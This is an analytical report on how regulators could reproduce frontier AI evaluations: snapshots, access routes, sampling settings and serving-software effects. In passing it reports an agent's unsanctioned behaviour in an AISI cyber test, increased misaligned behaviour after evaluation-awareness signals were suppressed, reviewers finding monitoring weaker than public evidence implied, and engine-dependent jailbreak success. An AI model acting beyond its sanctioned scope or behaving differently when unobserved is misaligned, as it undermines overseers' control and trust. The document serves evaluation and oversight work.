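A regulator can often fill these gaps by asking the developer, provided it knows what to ask and asks before the staff forget or leave. A general request for "all relevant details" is unlikely to work, because the developer has already decided that the missing ones are irrelevant. A form with specific fields is more useful, because an engineer who sees an empty box for the token budget will probably fill it in, even if they would not have thought to mention it.

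Tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words, is the hardest omission to repair. STREAM's sample text describes testers who try the evaluation on some of the tasks, read the transcripts for spurious failures, look for faults in the scoring and tools, and then revise their prompts and scaffold. The finished scaffold contains the results of this work. The record may mention that the testers revised it several times, but it probably leaves out the versions that failed and the reasons for changes such as a higher time limit. A regulator's first scaffold will therefore be closer to the developer's first version than to the finished one.

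Human grading has the same problem. In another of STREAM's invented examples, three experts grade each answer and disagree on 23% of the questions. They discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes and exclude the 7% of answers on which they still can't agree. The developer can report all these figures and the regulator can copy the procedure, but three other experts may find different arguments persuasive and exclude different answers.

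Reporting standards only partly cover this kind of knowledge. Reuel and colleagues leave pilot runs and changes made during a test out of Evaluation Cards because developers seldom publish records of them, and a form full of empty fields would discourage use. They expect other systems, such as plans registered before the test, to hold that information. A registered plan makes later changes easier to spot, but it can't describe how testers will repair a fault they haven't yet discovered. A regulator would probably learn more from watching the engineers run the test than from another form.

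### The public report and the fuller one

The EU's AI Office should get a fuller model report than the public does. There is no public example of a regulator comparing the two versions, but METR has repeatedly reviewed confidential versions of Anthropic's risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low and cites evaluations as part of its evidence. METR lacks a regulator's powers and assesses Anthropic's argument without repeating the tests, so its reviews show only how the fuller record can change a reader's judgement.

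The extra material has varied. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, then more evidence in writing and in conversation. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. Later, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic added a confidential supplement. It contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey on how employees used the models, which someone repeating the survey would need.

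The October 2026 review comes closest to the position of a regulator who has only a confidential document. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal version of the August 2026 report. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

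The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitoring at some length. An appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of its models and includes a part on evaluations of its automated monitoring. A careful reader could still come away with too favourable a view, because the description lacks particular cases. This is a good reason to ask developers for transcripts, especially of failures, before asking for longer descriptions.

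Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. They had no wider access to the company's data for this review, so they could judge only what Anthropic had chosen to write down internally.

METR had much more material for a second review of the same risk report, published in November. The material included a private version of the report and extensive other data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

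Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research differed in how confident they sounded. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was compatible with this, but a reader would not have guessed how close the figure was to two. Readers of an evaluation could be missing the same information if a developer reported that a model was "below the threshold" and left out the margin.

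According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. So the public can read METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

Redactions do not always matter this much. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. An outsider cannot tell from a blacked-out paragraph whether the missing text was important. METR has therefore negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what is missing. A regulator that publishes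 the results of a rerun could do the same.

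## Getting access to the same model snapshot

Even a complete, unredacted record is of little use for a rerun if the regulator can't run the model it describes. Developers test several versions under one product name and may release yet another, so a regulator can easily run the wrong one.

### One name, several models

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training and begin testing well before the last one. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes evaluations on intermediate checkpoints throughout training, followed by a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates. OpenAI also made helpful-only versions for some of the tests, and METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. Unless a model report specifies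 the version, a score for "o3" could belong to an intermediate checkpoint, a helpful-only version or a launch candidate.

Developers can also change a model without changing its name. In October 2024 Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the old name, so Epoch AI has to distinguish the two by release date. Claude Mythos Preview changed within about a month of its launch. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) completed a simulated cyberattack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A regulator that used this checkpoint to repeat a test from the launch might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had understated the original model's abilities.

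Developers' own comparisons have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes scores for older models, but warns that these may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. Two OpenAI reports could therefore give different scores for the same model name and both be correct.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos for sensitive research. A biology evaluation run on Fable would test its safeguards as much as its knowledge.

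The model that answers a prompt may not be the one named. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refuses some prompts about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and building advanced AI, or passes them to a less capable model, and notifies the user in either case. At first, however, Anthropic weakened the answers to some prompts about AI research without telling users. A regulator testing the model's AI research skills then would have got a low score without knowing why.

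To identify a snapshot, a record would need at least the five items in the table.

| Item | What to record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A cryptographic hash of the files | The regulator tests an earlier or later checkpoint |
| Tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens | The version or a hash | A regulator that runs the weights itself gives the model wrongly divided text |
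| System prompt | The full text | The model follows different standing instructions |
| Active safeguards | Any refusal training, and any filters that block or redirect prompts | Refusals look like a lack of ability |
| Reasoning setting | The exact level or limit | The model works on each task for more or less time than in the original test |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, so two matching hashes show that the files are the same. Developers rarely give outsiders such a precise way to identify a model. The nearest equivalent for customers is a dated name such as "o4-mini-2025-04-16", which identifies one release, but customers have to trust the developer that nothing has changed since.

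### The two versions of o3

A difference in scores can be hard to explain when the snapshot changes along with other parts of the evaluation, as happened with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In the demonstration, it scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, on which GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025).

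ARC Prize, a non-profit, tested both versions on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The results below come from its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Each run used a set of 100 tasks that ARC Prize does not publish.

| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Just over 25% (run by OpenAI) | About 10% (run by Epoch AI) |
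| ARC-AGI-1, less compute | 75.7% (6 samples per task) | 41% (low reasoning) |
| ARC-AGI-1, more compute | 87.5% (1,024 samples per task) | 53% (medium reasoning) |

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The preview handled only text, while the released version also accepted images, and OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, but had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark.

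Extra compute probably raised the ARC-AGI scores, because the model and the tasks stayed the same in each comparison. The preview gained almost 12 percentage points with about 172 times as much compute. The released model gained 12 points when ARC Prize raised its reasoning setting from low to medium.

That leaves a gap of almost 23 points between the preview's lower score and the released model's 53%. The released model returned no answer on seven tasks, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, a gap of almost 16 points would remain. Different weights or training data could explain that gap. So could compute, since there is no reason to think that six samples from the preview used as much compute as one medium-effort answer from the released model.

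Running the released model at its high reasoning setting might have narrowed the range of explanations, but the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, getting 82% of those right. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because there were too few answers, and it warned that the earliest answers were more often correct than the later ones. Depending on the other 63 tasks, the full score could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%, so the released model could conceivably match the preview at full effort.

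The o3 that OpenAI released in April was a different version from the preview tested in December. To isolate the effect of the model, someone would have had to run both with the same settings, but OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview's level of compute was not available in the released o3. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the December test on the April model.

The FrontierMath gap is harder to attribute to specific causes because the tester changed as well. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more compute or a different question set, with 180 problems instead of 290. OpenAI's statement to ARC Prize makes a different model a plausible fourth reason, though Epoch AI does not list it.

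The different questions probably do not explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later set of 290 contained all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the additional problems would still score about 16%. Epoch AI had removed ten published problems from the later set. If all ten were among the 45, the minimum score would fall to 12%, still slightly above what Epoch AI found.

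Differences in compute and scaffold could account for much of the remaining gap in scores. Epoch AI raised its token budget tenfold in November 2025, after noticing that models increasingly ran out of tokens, so a tight limit may have lowered the released o3's score in April of that year. No public result shows what the preview would have scored under Epoch AI's conditions.

A regulator trying to settle the matter now would also have to recover the old questions. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the benchmark.

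### Why the released model may be the wrong one

To test for dangerous abilities, a regulator often needs a model that is never released to the public. On OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats, the helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% in every category, while the launch candidates refused every question about operational planning. A regulator that put those planning questions to the released o3 would have learned that the model refused them, but not whether it could have answered them.

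Some developers adjust for refusals by calculation. OpenAI counts each refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper limit. On a 60-question test of practical know-how relevant to biological threats, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% without the adjustment and 90% with it. These figures correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. OpenAI uses the expert baseline of 80% as an indicative threshold, which the model exceeds only with the adjustment.

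SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation. The same answers would then score 38 out of 44, or 86%. This method assumes that the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others, which may be wrong if it refuses the hardest or most specialised ones. A helpful-only version would attempt all 60 questions, so this assumption would be unnecessary.

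But a helpful-only version is a separate model, and the training that removes refusals can change other abilities. Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, while a helpful-only version scored 0.35. The helpful-only version did better on a test of predicting whether coronaviruses could enter cells, scoring 0.45 to Astra's 0.42. OpenAI reported both scores for each test and used the higher one in its summary. To repeat this, a regulator would need both versions and a record of which one produced each score.

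Helpful-only access is not always enough to reproduce a developer's test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes how Anthropic suppressed internal signals related to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, and then saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. To repeat that experiment, a regulator would need to be able to alter the same signals, which an ordinary API doesn't allow even if it serves the right weights.

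### What becomes of old snapshots

A regulator may want to rerun a test years after the original, when customers may no longer have access to the model. OpenAI has already taken o3 out of production. Developers typically announce in advance when an API model will stop working, so outsiders have time to finish their experiments, but they don't learn from this whether the developer will keep the weights.

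Anthropic made a firmer promise in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Preserving the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company can run the models. The promise also seems to leave out any checkpoint or helpful-only version that the company used only for testing, which may be what a regulator needs.

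The retention periods in the EU's Code of Practice (ten years) and California's SB 53 (five years) apply to documents, not to the tested weights. The European Commission's regulation on access lets it demand weights, but the relevant article sets no retention period for them. A developer could apparently delete a checkpoint a week after testing it, as long as it kept the documents.

Once the Commission has issued a decision demanding access, the developer must provide it without undue delay, and deleting the model would be hard to defend. Before that, the Commission's power to prevent deletion is limited. It can order interim measures in urgent cases, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the rules, and a regulator that only wants to check a score will seldom be able to show either.

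The simplest solution is for a regulator to ask the developer, as soon as it receives a model report, to keep every snapshot that produced a result in the report, together with the tokenizer, system prompts and safeguards. It should also ask for the serving software, since the weights can't be run without it. Storing all this would cost little compared with training the model. Security is a more serious concern, because each additional copy could be stolen.

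Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that independent replication requires stable access, meaning that outsiders can keep using a model after newer versions have replaced it. Stable access also makes it harder for a developer to report only its best runs, since others can repeat them later.

### Checking that the right model is answering

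Suppose the developer still has the tested snapshot and offers to serve it to the regulator. The regulator would want to know that the model answering its prompts is that snapshot.

If the regulator can inspect the files, it can compute their hash and compare it with the one in the record. This works only if the developer recorded the hash when it ran the test, preferably by sending it to the regulator at the time. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove substitution. Even if the hashes match, a regulator testing through an API can't see whether the server has loaded those files.

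Hardware attestation could close that gap. Some processors can measure the software and data they load, then sign the measurement with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The regulator checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash it expects. It then has to trust the chip's design and the software that loads the model, rather than the developer's word. Charnock and colleagues caution that secure computing tools of this general kind must become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale.

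The remaining option is to compare outputs. Epoch AI did a simple version of this when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, an independent host. The model did as well there on public benchmarks as on DeepSeek's own service, which gave Epoch AI some reassurance that Fireworks had not degraded it. But two different models can have the same average score, so comparing the text itself is more sensitive.

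Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed such a comparison in 2024 under the name model equality testing. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted reference copy and to the service in question, collecting several outputs from each. A formula then measures how far apart the two collections are:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two reference outputs for the same prompt, y and y′ are two outputs from the service, and k is a measure of similarity, such as the number of positions at which two texts have the same character. If the two models are the same, a reference output resembles the service's outputs about as closely as it resembles other reference outputs, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is near zero.

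Even if the two models are the same, the result will rarely be exactly zero, because outputs vary by chance. The tester therefore mixes the outputs for each prompt, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the result many times. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester can reject the idea that the models are the same, with about a 5% risk of a false alarm.

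Small differences are easier to detect across many prompts. Suppose the reference model begins its answer to a prompt with "Yes" 70% of the time and the service does so 60% of the time. With ten outputs from each, the expected difference of 10 percentage points is far too small to detect, at about half its standard error. If the same shift appears on each of 100 prompts, the average difference is nearly five standard errors.

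With about ten outputs per prompt, the test by Gao and colleagues detected a typical alteration about three times in four (its median power across a range of alterations was 77%). They also applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024, and 11 gave outputs detectably different from those of the published weights. Because Meta had released the weights, the researchers could generate as many reference outputs as they liked.

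A regulator testing a closed model has no such reference. The five random samples that the Code requires in a model report are too few to serve as one, and they may come from long agent runs that never repeat. The regulator would do better to query the snapshot around the time of the original test, store several hundred short answers, and send the same prompts again before a rerun. Keeping the prompts and timing secret as far as possible would make it harder for the developer to prepare a special response.

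Passing the test would not prove that the models are identical, because the test may miss a change that is small or affects only topics the prompts don't cover. A developer might also send some requests to another model. Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that tests based on text alone have difficulty detecting subtle or deliberately hidden substitutions, and that the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens give stronger evidence when the service provides them.

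Failing the test is ambiguous too. A different temperature, system prompt or serving software can change the outputs even if the weights are identical. The test is most useful as an early warning that gives the regulator a reason to ask questions before spending money on a full rerun.

### Ways of reaching the model

A regulator could get access to a snapshot by four main routes. The table compares them for use in a rerun, assuming the developer has kept the snapshot.

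| Route | Snapshots available | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The released version, with its safeguards, until it retires | The developer need not know that a rerun is under way | No helpful-only version or earlier checkpoint |
| Private endpoint, an API reserved for the regulator | Any version the developer agrees to serve | The weights stay on the developer's servers | The regulator can't directly see which weights are running |
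| Weights in escrow with an independent custodian | The deposited files | Access can continue after the developer retires the model | The custodian needs strong security, suitable hardware and the serving software |
| Secure room at the developer | Any version, possibly with its internal workings | The regulator can compute the hash on site | The developer controls the building and much of the schedule |

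A private endpoint would probably be the best compromise for most reruns, especially if the regulator could make one visit to check the hash. The public API is good enough when the developer tested the released version with its safeguards on, but it may return less information than the developer saw. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra through the user API, summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyberattacks.

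Charnock and colleagues offer a more general classification with three levels. At the lowest level, an evaluator can send prompts and read outputs (black-box access) and gets minimal information about the model. The middle level adds grey-box access, such as seeing token probabilities or fine-tuning the model on new data, and the evaluator gets substantial information. At the highest level, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings (white-box access) and gets comprehensive information. They suggest that the lowest level might suit a minor update and the highest a model whose abilities have increased greatly.

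These levels mainly reflect how thoroughly an evaluator can search for hidden abilities. For a rerun, the right version matters more than deep access to it. Charnock and colleagues count access to earlier checkpoints and helpful-only versions as black-box access, so a regulator could repeat many of OpenAI's tests of o3 with prompts alone if OpenAI served the right snapshots.

Apollo Research proposes a rule that fits reruns better, which is that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. A regulator rerunning a test that used only prompts would need only to prompt the model, but if the original test altered the model's internal signals, the developer would have to provide a way to do the same.

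### Security objections

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about granting this access. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the developer's controls, and a helpful-only version could immediately assist with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues add that even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work with several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

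Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can grant deep access without handing over the weights. An API can expose selected internal information while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators can use temporary accounts limited to what their work requires, sign confidentiality agreements and examine the most sensitive material on site. Other industries use similar measures for audits. These arrangements take staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing it through common standards and a dedicated contact person.

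This is a convincing answer for private endpoints and secure rooms, but less so for escrow, which gives another organisation a full copy of the weights. The risks have also grown. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra to have reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it now encrypts the model's checkpoints and restricts access to them even inside the company. A regulator asking for a helpful-only version of such a model should expect security requirements at least as strict.

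Public testers are still working on their security. In October 2026 AISI described recent security changes to its evaluations of frontier models and the work that remained. It has also published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its cyber tests. A regulator that can't yet contain such a model would do better to run it on the developer's premises than to demand a copy.

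Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did there. This safeguard conflicts with the regulator's interests, and the Commission can have such logs switched off to protect an evaluation. As a compromise, an independent party could keep the detailed logs and let the developer consult them only if there were signs of theft or misuse.

Where no law compels access, the developer decides who gets which snapshot. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable US organisations had received it. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. It gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Mythos 5, so any test ENISA ran on it would have measured an older model than the one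 Anthropic's partners were already using.

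## Prompts, sampling settings and serving software

A regulator with the right model snapshot also needs the right prompt and sampling settings, which can be described on a page. The serving software, meaning the programs and hardware that run the model and return its answers, is much harder to describe, and on a simple test it can change the score more than the wording of the question does.

### How temperature and top-p work

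Before a model produces a token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. The software turns the logits into probabilities with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum is over all candidate tokens. Suppose there are only three, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
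|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

Top-p then keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "yes" and "no" together reach 91%, so top-p drops "maybe" and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 2, "yes" and "no" reach only about 81%, so "maybe" stays. Because the effect of each setting depends on the other, a record has to give both.

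A regulator may be unable to set the temperature or top-p of a reasoning model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, fixes top-p at 0.95 for its thinking model and doesn't let users change the temperature. Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set only one of the two. It then dropped support for both in Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and hosts. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that support for such settings differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts them with reasoning switched off.

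One likely reason is that a badly chosen setting can spoil a long chain of reasoning. Greedy decoding, for instance, can make some reasoning models repeat themselves, as Pape, Evertz and Schönherr point out in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026). Users of these models instead choose a reasoning level, such as low or high.

A locked setting helps a rerun if the developer ran its test through the same public service, because both teams used the same value. But a developer can test a model internally at a temperature that customers can't select. The regulator would need to know that value and have access to a private endpoint that accepts it.

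A written record can also list a setting that had no effect. OpenRouter ignores a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7, so a regulator could request a temperature of 0, get ordinary sampled answers and record "temperature 0" in good faith.

### How much the prompt matters

Epoch AI compared four public versions of GPQA-Diamond that have identical questions and answer options but quite different instructions for the model.

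| Library | Asks for step-by-step thinking | Required form of answer | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | None | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | Last line with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No | A letter | None | 1 |
| Groq's openbench | No | Last line with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

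Epoch AI found a six-point spread in scores across versions of the prompt with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, but this is probably noise, since scores varied about as much when Epoch reran the same version. So having to guess the wording of such a prompt would probably have little effect on a regulator's result.

Prompts mattered more for older models, which often answered immediately unless told to think step by step. Reasoning models do this without being told. Epoch AI finds that prompt wording typically has a small effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests but can still have a large effect on agents.

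Models also generally don't refuse GPQA-Diamond questions. On questions about weapons, the prompt's wording may determine whether a model with safeguards answers at all, so it would be rash to assume that differently worded prompts are interchangeable.

### The length limit

Of the sampling settings, the maximum response length can distort results the most. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the open model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K and changed only the number of tokens it could write.

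| Limit in tokens | Answers cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Raising the limit further, to 4,096 tokens, improved no answers and made one worse. So the regulator doesn't have to match the developer's limit exactly, as long as both limits let the model finish its answers.

The token limit needed depends on the model and the task. With reasoning switched on, the same Qwen model used all 256 of its allowed tokens for thinking and scored 8.4%. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 tokens per answer on GPQA-Diamond.

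Verma recommends reporting both the length limit and the share of answers that hit it. This is good advice for developers, because readers can then tell whether the score measures ability or lack of space. A regulator can also count the cut-off answers in its own run. If there are many, it should raise the limit before concluding that the developer overstated the score.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

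Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random choice, the same model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

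Computing a logit takes a very large number of such additions. Changing their order usually alters only the last digits, which makes no difference if one token's logit is much higher than the others. If two tokens are almost tied, the change may alter which one is chosen. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the answer can then differ too.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of additions changes. A server handles requests from several users together, in a batch. To keep the processors busy, it divides up the additions differently for small and large batches. An outsider's prompt therefore goes through slightly different arithmetic depending on how many other people are using the service.

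The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in 8. When the engineers rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the run took 42 seconds with the rewritten calculations, compared with 26 seconds without them.

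*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributed the variation to the unpredictable order in which a processor's parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines replies that a model producing text normally uses no operation that depends on this order, and that repeating one multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gave exactly the same result. In its experiment, fixing the batch problem alone removed all the variation, which supports that view. This helps a regulator, because software can make the arithmetic independent of the batch.

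### Numerical precision

Rounding errors are larger when the software stores numbers in fewer bits. The common format BF16 keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, FP16 about three and FP32 about seven. Yuan and colleagues tested four open models at temperature zero under 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU (the processors that run the model), two GPU counts and three batch sizes.

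One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had scores on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, that varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. In BF16, the length of its answer to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

Much of that instability in the score comes from the small size of the test. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's score varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere between set-ups. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than two points on AIME.

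Yuan and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged many attempts. In BF16, the reasoning model's average on AIME varied between set-ups by 1.7 points with 16 attempts at each problem, and by 0.4 points with 64. A new random seed could easily produce this much variation, so rounding seems to add little to the existing chance variation once a tester samples and averages.

The obvious remedy is FP32, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as stable. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) recalculate only the last step in FP32, and only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. This raised the share of answers that were identical between BF16 and FP16 by 22 to 36 percentage points on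 one type of GPU, while adding less than 4% to the response time. The benefit disappeared when the server handled eight or more requests at once, so the method would help little on a busy public service.

### Different text, similar score

Exact wording matters much less to a regulator than the score, and the wording often changes with little effect on the score. Du and colleagues compared the BF16 and FP16 number formats on identical hardware, and between 49% and 100% of the answers differed, depending on the model and test. On a set of programming tasks, one Qwen model wrote exactly the same program in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but the two versions either both worked or both failed in 97.6% of cases.

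Verma found much the same after switching on prefix caching, which lets a server reuse earlier calculations for prompts that begin alike. In three models, this altered between 34% and 47% of the answers to GSM8K problems but moved the average score by less than one point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right.

Gains and losses that cancel out in the overall score can hide many changes in individual results. On GSM8K, Du and colleagues found that 19% of the problems in another Qwen test changed between right and wrong when the format changed. A regulator that compares its results with the developer's task by task should therefore expect some disagreements even if nothing is wrong.

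The reassuring figures come from short tasks with one answer each. They may not apply to agents, which may take hundreds of steps and can end up in a different part of a network if an early command differs.

### When the serving software changes the score

Software that changes the test without notice is a bigger problem than rounding. Pape and colleagues ran five open models on five popular inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate text. They also ran each model on a reference program called transformers. They kept the weights, prompts, temperature (zero) and GPU type the same throughout, and each engine handled one request at a time.

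The engine usually made little difference to GSM8K scores. Qwen3 4B's scores, for example, were within 0.4 points across all engines. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% on the reference program and 61.87% on the Ollama engine, a gap of 16.6 points.

Ollama put an extra beginning-of-text token in front of the prompt, even with the option set that should have left the prompt unchanged. It also applied an unrequested penalty for repeating words, which is harmful in mathematics because a solution has to repeat its numbers. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. A second engine, LMDeploy, added the same kind of token, which lowered its score by 4.70 points. The other three engines scored within a quarter of a point of the reference.

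A record that gave the full prompt and a temperature of zero would have been accurate for both the run that scored 78% and the one that scored 62%. To tell the runs apart, a reader would also need to know the serving engine's name, version and default settings.

On GPQA-Diamond, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring engines ranged from 3.5 to 8.6 points, depending on the model. The engines' default settings explain part of this gap. Pape and colleagues traced some of the rest to optimisations such as prefix caching, but found none that consistently raised or lowered scores. The benchmark has 198 questions, so a handful of near-ties going the other way can move the score by several points.

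The choice of engine can also affect safety tests. When Pape and colleagues tried to jailbreak the DeepSeek model, their success rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. They tested only fairly small open models, with at most 30 billion parameters. Frontier developers use their own serving systems, which may behave better or worse.

### Hosts that cut answers short

Most outsiders send requests to a company that hosts the model rather than running the serving software themselves, and an open model may have dozens of hosts. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs each, and found that every model's score varied by host.

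Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers before reaching the length limit. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras enforced lower limits than they advertised, so they cut answers short even when Epoch AI requested longer ones. Others refused requests because they had received too many. When Epoch AI reached gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, the reasoning setting wasn't passed on, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high.

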